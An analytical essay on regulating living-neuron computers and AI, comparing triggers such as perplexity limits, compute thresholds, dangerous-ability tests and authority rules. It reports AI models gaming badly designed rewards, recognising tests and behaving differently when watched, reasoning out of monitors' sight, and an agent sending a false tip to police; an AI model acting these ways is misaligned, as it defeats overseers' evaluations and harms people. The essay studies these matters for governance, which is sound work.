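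*Integrating neural organoids and AI* (Harris, McGivern and colleagues, 2026) compares organoids with the brain tissue that surgeons remove from patients. This tissue can be much larger than an organoid, with mature cells and an intact structure, and it may once have helped to store memories. Yet people generally regard it as unconscious and think they owe it nothing. The comparison is a strong argument for treating the two kinds of tissue alike, but it is weaker evidence that neither can feel, because people could be wrong about the removed tissue.

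They mainly object that talk of consciousness draws attention away from more immediate problems. They list the risks of combining organoids with AI and rate the evidence for each. They count contaminated cell lines, biased algorithms and disputes over private data as "observed", because these have already happened in related fields. They call it "plausible" that software controlling a closed loop could learn to exploit flaws in how people measure its success. Consciousness is the only risk they rate as merely "possible", meaning there is no evidence for or against it. They think it gets so much attention because press offices exaggerate, a suffering "mini-brain" is easy to imagine, and fears about general AI have spread to the debate on organoids.

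The ranking is reasonable, but it doesn't show that attention to consciousness takes attention away from other risks. Hoes and Gilardi's experiments found no such effect on public concern about AI, though an ethics committee has limited time. Harris and colleagues also want ethicists to specify early warning signs of consciousness. They accept monitoring but oppose legislation based on speculation, so they disagree with Birch and Browning more about whether to prepare laws in advance than about what to watch for.

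### Could these systems become dangerous to people?

Some people want to restrict organoid research for a different reason, which is to slow the development of AGI. One forum user assumed that the fastest route to AGI would combine digital AI with organoids, and suggested campaigning on ethical grounds for tighter restrictions on organoid research. The same user conceded that the research would probably help to treat brain diseases. Someone replied that organoids seem much less dangerous than digital AI because they can't easily copy themselves, hide on other computers or expand their own abilities.

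The evidence favours the reply. According to Milford and colleagues, DishBrain's makers had suggested that intelligence based on living neurons might arrive before AGI. Since then, AI running on ordinary chips has learned to break into networks and help prove famous theorems, while cultures of neurons are still learning to find food on a six-by-six grid. Restricting organoids would do very little to slow AGI, and it could delay treatments. It could also weaken the case for protecting the tissue, because if campaigners warned about suffering mainly to slow AI, people would have good reason to distrust the next such warning.

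Thomas Hartung of Johns Hopkins University is a leading advocate of "organoid intelligence", the effort to build computers from organoids. In the 2023 article *AI Could Be Made Obsolete by 'Biocomputers' Running on Human Brain Cells*, he says that people remain in control as long as they control the input, the output and the feedback about what the output did. He says the problem would begin if people gave such a system autonomy, and he thinks no machine, whether made of silicon or cells, should make decisions about human life. He expected organoids to take decades to become comparable to any type of computer.

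Today's devices easily meet Hartung's condition. People choose which pulses the cells receive, how to interpret their firing, and what happens after a mistake. The condition might not be enough for a more capable system. People designed every trading program involved in the flash crash of 2010, but nobody foresaw how the programs would interact. Control over feedback also doesn't protect the tissue, since whoever has that control can send as many unpleasant pulses as they like.

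A more realistic danger, which participants at Asilomar noted, is that someone could use organoids to develop biological weapons that attack the human nervous system. This would require no intelligence in the tissue. None of the participants wanted to ban research on infections in organoids, which could lead to treatments for devastating brain diseases, but several wanted the existing rules on research with potential military or terrorist uses to cover it.

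### What expert bodies advised

The Transmitter's *What is the future of organoid and assembloid regulation* reports that researchers at Asilomar agreed that organoids are still too simple to require immediate action, but wanted to start preparing. Some proposed checking whether organoids are approaching the complexity of simple animals that are evidently sentient, and looking for signs such as sustained rhythmic activity, responses to stimuli, and evidence that the tissue represents its own internal state. Certain combinations of size, complexity and function would trigger a mandatory ethical review. At present, the International Society for Stem Cell Research's guidelines only require scientists to report work on organoids in a dish, however complex.

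The participants did not set any thresholds, which would be hard to do. An organoid can have as many neurons as a bee without resembling it in any other way, and the behavioural tests for bees require a body. Rhythmic activity alone is a doubtful sign. A team had already recorded it in organoids by 2019, so if it were enough to trigger a review, some organoids would have needed one years ago.

Monitoring also requires records, and one working group at Asilomar pointed out that nobody knows how much organoid research is going on, because there is no central register. The bioethicist Insoo Hyun, who has helped to write every version of the society's guidelines, told Hamilton (2025) that experts had preferred to see how the research progressed before recommending oversight, but that it had now progressed far enough. His most immediate concern was for animals that receive organoid transplants,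 who can certainly suffer. His view is compatible with the agreement that no immediate action was needed, if "action" means restricting research rather than monitoring it.

Patient advocates at the meeting did not want research to slow down. In Stanford Medicine's *Considering assembloids and organoids*, Sergiu Pașca, who led the conference with Greely, recalls how clearly they described the urgent need for new therapies. Delaying those therapies would be a serious drawback of restricting disease research, but it is a weaker argument for leaving commercial computing unrestricted. A rule would have to distinguish between the two, since researchers can use the same device to test a drug or play a video game.

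British experts reached similar conclusions in May. The Nuffield Council on Bioethics' *Neural organoids* (2026) makes nine recommendations:

| Who would act | What they would do |
|---|---|
| Government | Work out options for regulating new biotechnologies by law |
| Tissue banks, regulators, funders and journal editors | Write guidance that defines sentience in organoids and identifies possible signs of it |
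| Tissue banks | Refuse tissue to foreign projects that would breach British law or ethical standards |
| Research funders | Pay for work on what the public thinks |
| Universities and companies | Log every organoid project |
| Biobanks, institutions, funders and regulators | Discuss how to collect these data centrally |
| Home Office | Update its 2016 guidance on putting human material into animals |
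| Research institutions and biobanks | Tell donors about foreseeable uses in organoids |
| Scientists and journal editors | Describe organoids accurately and use standard terms |

None of these would stop anyone from building or selling a living-neuron computer. The council thinks new legislation would be premature and disproportionate because organoids lack the complexity that might indicate sentience, but it wants the government to keep the question under review.

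The second recommendation matters most for computing. The Nuffield Council on Bioethics would use the guidance to identify "sentience candidates", Birch's term for things that might realistically be sentient, and to prompt extra ethical review for them. The Council lists connection to a computer among the factors that could make sentience more likely, so tissue in a closed loop might get more scrutiny than the same tissue in a dish. Britain has already acted under this kind of uncertainty. It extended its animal welfare law to octopuses, crabs and their relatives after a review led by Birch judged them against eight criteria, some anatomical and some behavioural.

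A register of projects would be useful but incomplete. The Swiss company FinalSpark rents access to its neurons for about $1,000 a month, and customers don't have to disclose what they use them for. A British register might record a university's project but miss a private customer who rents the neurons from home. British law also has a gap, because the Human Tissue Act doesn't cover material made outside the body from human cells.

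China went further in April 2025, when a national ethics committee issued what may be the first guidelines specifically on organoid research. They call for researchers to use several methods, including recordings of electrical activity, to watch for signs of consciousness. But like the proposals from Asilomar, they give no numerical threshold at which a reading should cause concern.

### What donors agreed to

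Even if the tissue feels nothing, people who donated the original cells, for example as skin samples for medical research, might not want them to become part of a computer. Participants at Asilomar expected some donors to have religious or moral objections to artificial life or to hybrids of people and machines. American research has found that some people see an organoid as an extension of the donor. The idea that an organoid would keep a donor's memories is scientifically implausible, but donors don't need a scientific reason to refuse this use of their cells.

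Donors usually give broad consent, which lets scientists use their cells in studies that haven't been planned yet. Because stem cells can be stored for years, these studies can include uses that nobody had imagined when the donor consented. Under tiered consent, donors choose from a list of uses at the start. Under dynamic consent, researchers ask them again when a new use arises. Both cost more to run than broad consent, and some donors would prefer not to be contacted again. Participants at Asilomar could not agree on the best approach.

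Advocates of organoid computing also consider the matter unsettled. In *Brain organoids and organoid intelligence*, Hartung, Morales Pantoja and Smirnova (2024) ask how consent could adequately cover a contribution to an intelligent system and who would own the result.

There is a strong case for asking donors specifically whether their cells may be used for computing. Companies already sell these devices, so this use is easy to foresee, and they would need to ask only a few people because a few donors can supply the neurons for many machines. Some past donors can no longer be contacted, but companies could avoid using their cells for computing.

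### Acting before an industry forms

Most of the advice from Asilomar and the Nuffield Council is about research, but a pseudonymous online essay argues that selling the technology is the more urgent problem. Its author coined the term "brain farming" for a possible industry that would exploit new forms of consciousness for their computing power. The author sees a significant risk that companies unwilling to do this would lose business to less scrupulous rivals, some of them in countries with few rules. Suffering could then become as routine as it is in factory farms, and economic momentum and entrenched interests would make restrictions much harder to introduce. The author accepts that the CL1 itself probably has little or no moral value, but suggests considering a global moratorium on widespread sales of devices like it. The essay takes no position on whether the research should continue.

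The essay quotes Brett Kagan of Cortical Labs, who had already considered what would happen if his systems became conscious. He thinks this is very unlikely, but says that if it did happen, people would have to decide whether it was right to experiment on the systems. He points out that people already test on and eat animals that he believes have some level of consciousness.

Kagan's comparison supports regulation more than he suggests. Animal experiments are legal in Britain, but scientists need a licence, which they can get only for certain purposes, such as medical research, and only if the expected benefits justify the harm. If neurons on a chip were sentient, using them to find a drug for epilepsy might meet that standard, but using them to play Doom would not, nor would using them to detect fraud if ordinary software could do it better. The fact that people eat animals shows only what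 society tolerates, which is the essay's concern.

The argument about timing is reasonable too. As Collingridge observed about cars, a technology is easiest to change before many people depend on it, and the Singapore data centre has only 20 units so far. But for now, a moratorium would be out of proportion to the risk. A ban on sales would mostly affect customers who study diseases and test drugs, and there is almost no evidence that a flat culture of neurons can suffer.

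Smaller steps are easier to justify. Companies could ask every customer how they plan to use the neurons, and could state in advance what evidence of suffering would make them stop selling. One of the essay's complaints is that Cortical Labs has not committed to stopping even if it finds that its products suffer. Since Kagan considers consciousness so unlikely, he should expect the company to lose very little by making such a promise.

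## Which capabilities should set off which precautions

If Cortical Labs promised to stop selling its devices once they showed particular signs of suffering, those signs would be the trigger for a precaution. Governments and AI companies already use triggers for other systems. A trigger may depend on how a system compares with people, how much computation went into training it, what dangerous things it can do, or what its owners allow it to do.

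### How a trigger works

In 2024 Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, described "if-then commitments," under which a developer must have certain protections in place if its AI model gains a certain ability, and must delay releasing or even developing the model until they are. One of his examples was a model that could talk a beginner through making a weapon of mass destruction. Its developer would have to make sure ordinary users could not easily get that help. Open Philanthropy notes that people with very different beliefs about AI progress can accept such a rule, since nobody has to act until a model gains the ability in question.

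A trigger needs a measurement, a threshold, a response and a safety margin. The margin is necessary because a model can improve between tests and because a test can underestimate it:

trigger level = dangerous level − largest likely gain before the next test − largest likely underestimate

If a model becomes dangerous at 100 points on some scale, might gain 15 points before the next test, and might be 10 points more capable than its test score shows, the developer should act at 75. If the safeguards take longer to build than the time between tests, the developer should allow for what the model might gain while they are being built. Google DeepMind uses such a margin. In 2025 it reported that Gemini 2.5 Pro had reached the alert threshold for hacking, though not the dangerous level. A wider margin gives more time to prepare but produces more false alarms.

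Tying precautions to capabilities depends on measuring those capabilities well. Open Philanthropy warned in a call for research proposals that tests of AI capabilities were not on track to be good enough for this purpose.

### Limits on how far AI may exceed people

On 30 November 2026 Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief executive and president, proposed limits on how much smarter than people AI may become. The limits would rise as safety methods and human abilities improved, and developers would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before going past each one. They argue in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* that people might lose control of even a well-behaved system if it went far beyond their understanding. They gave no number for the limits. NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) quotes Altman calling the proposal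 "a high-level idea" whose details will matter a lot.

Their suggested yardstick is perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. A model reads text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives a probability to each possible next token. If p is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next, then over N tokens

log-perplexity = −(1/N) × the sum of ln p

In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki, the company's chief scientist, compares models by how well they predict text, with lower scores being better. He puts GPT-3.5 at about 0.99 and GPT-4 at about 0.91. A later model, at about 0.76, began producing groundbreaking mathematics. If the scores use natural logarithms, as is usual, GPT-3.5 typically gave the right token a probability of 37%, and the later model 47%. Pachocki expects more transformative abilities between 0.70 and 0.68, or around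 50%, but doesn't know what they will be. He wants developers to agree on a limit and not pass it until they reach a specific milestone in monitoring AI, such as a successor to the current method of reading a model's written reasoning.

Developers can measure perplexity before the later stages of training, and it doesn't max out as ordinary tests do, but it is an odd basis for a limit defined relative to human ability. In 2022 Buck Shlegeris and colleagues found that people were worse than even fairly small language models at predicting the next token of web text, so by this measure AI passed people years ago. Nobody knows what log-perplexity would correspond to being twice as capable as a person. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* quotes Yudkowsky's remark that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which level of perplexity.

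Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He calls pretraining loss, another name for log-perplexity, an excellent research tool but a flawed basis for a limit. His main objection is that it measures only pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text, and not reinforcement learning, the later stage in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for doing them well. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a detailed Chinese account of the reply, gives his figures for four OpenAI models. The capability scores come from Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks.

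| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, the most capable of the four. Mowshowitz observes that OpenAI's pretraining figures barely changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, so a perplexity limit would have missed nearly all of the company's progress in that period.

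Kaplan also thinks developers could easily distort the measure. They could change the last phase of pretraining so that a model predicts text a little worse but is just as useful after reinforcement learning. This would cost almost nothing, because customers don't pay for low perplexity. To make a model look worse on practical tests, a company would have to make the product worse or lie. Outsiders couldn't easily detect the distortion. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) points out that OpenAI measured its figures on its own private code, so nobody else can verify them.

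His last objection is that a cap on pretraining would push companies to use more reinforcement learning, which he considers riskier because a badly designed reward can teach a model to chase scores. The evidence for this is weaker. Among four recent Claude models, the ones with stronger pretraining scored better on an automated test for misaligned behaviour, from 3.19 for the smallest model to 2.67 for Fable 5.2, where lower is better. But Kaplan acknowledges that Fable 5.2 also showed the most awareness of being tested, so it may have behaved well because it recognised the test. He also accepts OpenAI's concern that models with stronger pretraining can do more reasoning without writing it down, though he expects better monitoring models to compensate.

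Pachocki had already admitted that perplexity is hard to compare between companies and doesn't capture gains from reasoning, so he and Kaplan largely agree on its weaknesses. Perplexity looks useful as an early warning but poor as the only limit. According to IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, Kaplan would combine it with capability benchmarks, direct tests of whether models can evade monitoring, and a pause before a company uses a new model to develop the next one.

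Even a perfect limit based on human ability would leave out weaker systems, and OpenAI has often defended leaving them out. *Governance of superintelligence* (2023) argued that applying strict rules to systems far below the danger level would distract from the most powerful ones. *AI progress and recommendations* (November 2025) asked for minimal extra regulation of AI about as capable as the systems of the time. This is a fair argument against licensing every chatbot, but it does little to justify exempting a biological tool, whose danger does not depend on its general intelligence.

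### Training compute

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations that go into training a model. Developers can estimate it before they start:

operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Compute is attractive as a trigger mainly because developers can estimate it before training a model, when they cannot yet test the model's behaviour. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. Its developer must notify the European Commission, test the model, reduce the risks and report serious incidents. California's SB 53, which Governor Newsom signed in September 2025, a year after he vetoed SB 1047, sets the threshold at 10²⁶. Developers above that threshold must report on each new frontier model and disclose critical safety incidents, and those with annual revenue above $500 million must also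 publish a safety framework. These requirements are mild, which is appropriate because training compute is only a rough measure of a model's capabilities.

California's threshold of 10²⁶ operations already looks too high. Kaplan disclosed that most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer operations than that to train. He thinks a company might soon be able to stay at the frontier indefinitely without a training run that large. A developer with one model above the threshold falls under SB 53, but it must publish release reports only for the models above it. Anthropic has been asking since June for a threshold of 10²⁵, according to 机器之心.

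Any fixed compute threshold will become outdated as training methods improve. If efficiency tripled every year, a model that takes 10²⁶ operations to train today would take 10²⁶ ÷ 3², or about 1.1 × 10²⁵, in two years. Lawmakers can lower the threshold, but then it will apply to more and more ordinary models. A developer that trained a mediocre model wastefully would also have to file the same reports as one that trained a dangerous model.

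Compute is an even worse guide to narrow systems. The largest version of Evo 2, a model that reads and writes DNA sequences, has 40 billion parameters and learned from 9.3 trillion letters of DNA. Its training took about 6 × 40 billion × 9.3 trillion, or 2.2 × 10²⁴ operations, which is less than a quarter of the EU's threshold and about a 45th of California's. Its makers left viruses that infect people and other complex organisms out of the training data, but including them would have taken about the same compute. President Joe Biden's 2023 executive order on AI set a separate, lower threshold of 10²³ operations for models trained mainly on biological sequences, but President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

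*How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?* (Westover and Sheffield, 2026) proposes limiting the compute a company uses to improve AI, rather than setting a threshold for each training run. Such a limit would be harder to evade by training smaller models. But someone would have to decide which work counts as improving AI, and companies would have a strong incentive to relabel that work as something else. Westover and Sheffield therefore prefer to count some harmless work by mistake than to miss work that speeds up AI. That is sensible if the aim is to slow the leading companies, but measuring this compute doesn't show whether a particular model is dangerous.

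### Dangerous abilities

AI companies' safety policies mostly set thresholds for particular abilities. OpenAI's April 2025 framework rates a model "High" in biology if it gives people with basic training meaningful help in creating a known biological or chemical threat. It rates a model "High" in cybersecurity if the model can carry out whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets by itself, or can find and exploit useful flaws automatically. The framework requires safeguards before OpenAI releases such a model. Google DeepMind's September 2025 framework sets its thresholds in biology and hacking at the point where a model would help attackers enough to cause additional harm on a severe scale.

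Anthropic's policy has a similar threshold for biological weapons. The company added safeguards in May 2025 because it could not rule out that Claude Opus 4 had reached that threshold. The 2025 policy set no formal threshold for hacking. When Anthropic held back Mythos Preview a year later, it relied on its own judgement of the danger. This worked in that case, but it gave outsiders no rule to hold the company to.

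To test a biological threshold, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, suggests a trial like the one Hong and colleagues ran, in which beginners attempt stand-in tasks with or without the model. This is a much better test than a written exam because it measures what people can do with the model's advice. But Hong and colleagues needed eight weeks in a laboratory and published their results about half a year after the models came out. A company that releases a new model every couple of months cannot run such a trial for every release, so it has to rely on quicker tests and leave a wider safety margin.

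A threshold based on a dangerous ability is closer to the harm than one based on perplexity or compute, and it can apply to a system far below human level. Its main weakness is that someone has to think of the danger beforehand. Pachocki's warning about unknown abilities is a good reason to keep a general measure such as perplexity as well. Company thresholds also bind only the companies that adopt them, while anyone can download most of the biological tools that RAND rated as high concern.

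### Use and authority

A rule can also depend on what a system is for, however capable it is. The EU's AI Act classes AI as high-risk if people use it for purposes such as screening job applicants, deciding who gets credit, marking exams or controlling critical infrastructure. The provider must assess the risks, keep technical records and design the system so that a person can oversee and stop it. These requirements were due to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the Commission proposed to postpone them, in most cases to as late as December 2027.

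Financial regulators have used the same approach for years. European law requires any firm that trades by algorithm to test its programs, limit their orders and be able to cancel all orders at once. These requirements apply whether a program follows one line of arithmetic or uses advanced AI. This is appropriate because the flash crash involved very simple programs with permission to sell billions of dollars' worth of contracts.

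Rules based on a system's use fail when people use it in a way that nobody listed. Claude Haiku 4.5's false tip to the Philadelphia police would probably have fallen outside the EU's high-risk category even in Europe, because the category covers tools that the police use, not programs that write to them. A better trigger for agents would be permission to take consequential actions without a person's approval. The precaution could be modest, such as requiring approval before an agent submits a form to a public body. Such a rule has to be fairly narrow, though, or people will have to approve every restaurant booking and will soon stop reading the requests.

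Malicious users are a more serious problem because they will not register high-risk uses, such as attacking a hospital.

### Five systems compared

The strengths of these triggers are easier to see when the same systems go through all of them. The comparison uses one version of each rule:

- **Human-relative limit:** log-perplexity below 0.70 on a shared text test.
- **Compute:** more than 10²⁶ training operations.
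- **Dangerous ability:** substantial help with biological weapons or with attacks on well-defended networks, in tests that every developer must run.
- **Authority:** permission to take consequential actions without a person's approval.
- **Sentience review:** living neural tissue in a closed loop, which is one of the factors on the Nuffield Council's list.

"Misses" means the system poses a danger but the rule doesn't apply to it. "Not needed" means the rule doesn't apply and the system poses no danger of that kind.

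| System | Human-relative limit | Compute | Dangerous ability | Authority | Sentience review |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier language model | Misses | May miss | Catches | Misses misuse | Uncertain |
| Small language-model agent | Misses | Misses | Misses | Catches | Uncertain |
| Biological design tool | Misses | Misses | Catches | Misses | Not needed |
| Trading algorithm | Misses | Misses | Misses | Catches | Not needed |
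| Living-neuron computer | Not needed | Not needed | Not needed | Not needed | Probably flags needlessly |

The frontier language model, one like Mythos Preview, is dangerous because it is skilled at hacking. Pachocki writes that transformative cybersecurity abilities have already appeared below 0.8, but no published OpenAI figure is below 0.70 yet, so a limit at 0.70 comes too late. The compute rule may miss the model because most Claude models of 2026 were under its threshold. A test of hacking ability catches it. The authority rule would apply if the model acted as an agent, but not if an attacker asked it for a working exploit and then used it. The sentience review covers only tissue, so it excludes the model. It is uncertain whether that is a mistake, because a model that learned from human writing can describe pain convincingly whether or not it feels any.

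The small agent, Haiku 4.5 with web access, is weaker than the frontier models, so the perplexity limit doesn't cover it. A model of its size would almost certainly fall below the compute line too. A test for dangerous abilities finds nothing alarming, because filling in a form is an ordinary ability. Only the authority rule addresses what went wrong. Whether the agent is sentient is as uncertain as it is for the larger model.

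A biological design tool that works on proteins or DNA has no meaningful score on a test of ordinary text, and it can fall far below the compute line, as Evo 2 does. The dangerous-ability rule covers it only because this comparison assumes that every developer must run the tests. The companies' present policies would not cover a tool from a university laboratory. The authority rule doesn't apply, because the tool only proposes designs and a person carries them out. There is no reason to suspect that the tool can suffer, so it doesn't need a sentience review.

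The trading algorithm is the selling program from 2010. It could not predict text, nobody trained it, and it could only calculate 9% of a number, so none of the first three rules in the table applied to it. It also plainly needed no sentience review. But it had authority to sell without anyone approving each order, and a rule about authority would have led someone to ask why it had no price limit.

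The living-neuron computer, a CL1 playing Doom, has no text score, no count of training operations, no dangerous ability and no authority outside the game. It poses no danger to people, so it doesn't need the rules based on these. If someone connected it to real equipment, the authority rule would apply, as it would to ordinary software. The closed loop sets off a sentience review, which is probably unnecessary because there is almost no evidence that a flat culture can suffer. But an unnecessary review is a small burden compared with an unnecessary ban, and the same rule would require a review of a more complex organoid in a closed loop, where it might be worthwhile.

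The human-relative limit catches none of the five systems. It can still serve its purpose of controlling more capable machines, but it cannot replace rules for weaker ones. Together, thresholds for dangerous abilities and rules about authority catch all four systems that could harm people, and each catches some that the other misses. Ability thresholds suit systems whose output is dangerous if misused, and should lead to safeguards or limits on access. Authority rules suit systems that act, and should lead to approval steps, spending limits and a means of stopping them. Regulators can still use compute to decide which large developers to examine first.

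### Who measures, and what happens when a test is inconclusive

The companies that build the most advanced models usually run the tests themselves and decide whether a model has reached a threshold. They know their models best, but they also lose money if a threshold delays a release.

Outside review helps. For example, Anthropic let METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI, see internal data and interview staff to find out how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that METR concluded Anthropic was developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier. Anthropic then redacted much of the report. Sam McCandlish, one of its co-founders, accepted that this made METR's work harder to check but argued that the details could help others speed up too. His concern is reasonable, but the redactions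 leave the public relying on the company's judgement about what to hide.

The study also showed that Anthropic's safety policy has a badly defined threshold, "dramatic acceleration" of AI research. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes Ajeya Cotra of METR, who thought that Anthropic had already crossed it. METR estimated a speed-up of about 1.3 to 3 times, and people can disagree about where in that range "dramatic" begins. A numerical threshold would have left less room for argument.

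Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wants a law that sets out who tests AI models. According to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026), government agencies or licensed independent organisations would do the testing, and a regulator could ban the release of a model that was too dangerous. Independent experts would also work inside each company with the same access as employees. This would be a clear improvement on outside reviews that happen only when a company invites them, although a small developer might struggle to meet requirements designed for Anthropic.

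Better examiners would still get unclear results. Suppose a company had promised extra safeguards if AI made beginners at least twice as likely to succeed at a typical laboratory task. The pooled estimate by Hong and colleagues was 1.4 times, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62. Given that result, the company would do nothing if its rule was to act only when the best estimate reaches 2, but it would add the safeguards if its rule was to act unless the test rules out 2. A trigger is therefore incomplete until the company has decided how to treat an unclear result.

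Tests can also be too easy. METR estimates how long a software task a model can complete, measured by the time the task takes a human programmer. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reports an estimate of 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with an interval from 5 to 66 hours. The model had solved some of the hardest tasks in the set, so METR could not determine the upper limit of its ability. By November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) were warning in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that abilities relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure.

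Test results can also be wrong because models recognise that they are being tested, and the direction of the error is not always obvious. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* describes models that often reasoned about what an evaluation was looking for. The researchers expected these models to behave better in tests, but the models heeded warnings more often in real use. The scores were still useful for comparing models, but less useful for deciding whether a model had crossed an absolute threshold, which is what a trigger requires.

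Collingridge's advice to prefer decisions that people can correct later suggests that, before releasing a model for anyone to download, a developer should treat an unclear test result as if the model had reached the threshold. If the model stays on the company's own computers, the developer could go ahead with temporary safeguards and a deadline for a better test. Without a deadline, the temporary safeguards could last for years without anyone repeating the test.

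### Rules for living-neuron computers as computers

One major law, the EU's AI Act, probably covers living-neuron computers as computers. It applies to "machine-based" systems that infer from their inputs how to produce outputs. In guidelines from February 2025, the European Commission counted biological or organic systems as machine-based if they provide computational capacity. The guidelines aren't binding, and courts ultimately decide what the Act covers. But the Doom system would probably qualify even without the guidelines, because it includes ordinary software that learned from the game.

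The AI Act would impose very few requirements on these cultured-neuron devices. Playing Doom is not a high-risk use, and the Act exempts systems developed solely for scientific research. If a bank used cultured neurons to decide who gets a loan, it would have to meet the same requirements as a bank using silicon. The compute thresholds in Europe and California don't fit these devices, because they are set in arithmetic operations and a neuron doesn't perform any that a regulator could count.

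The AI Act also protects people rather than the tissue. The rules that might protect the tissue concern research, donated cells and animals. Most of them don't depend on whether the tissue is part of a computer, though the Nuffield Council's proposed guidance would.
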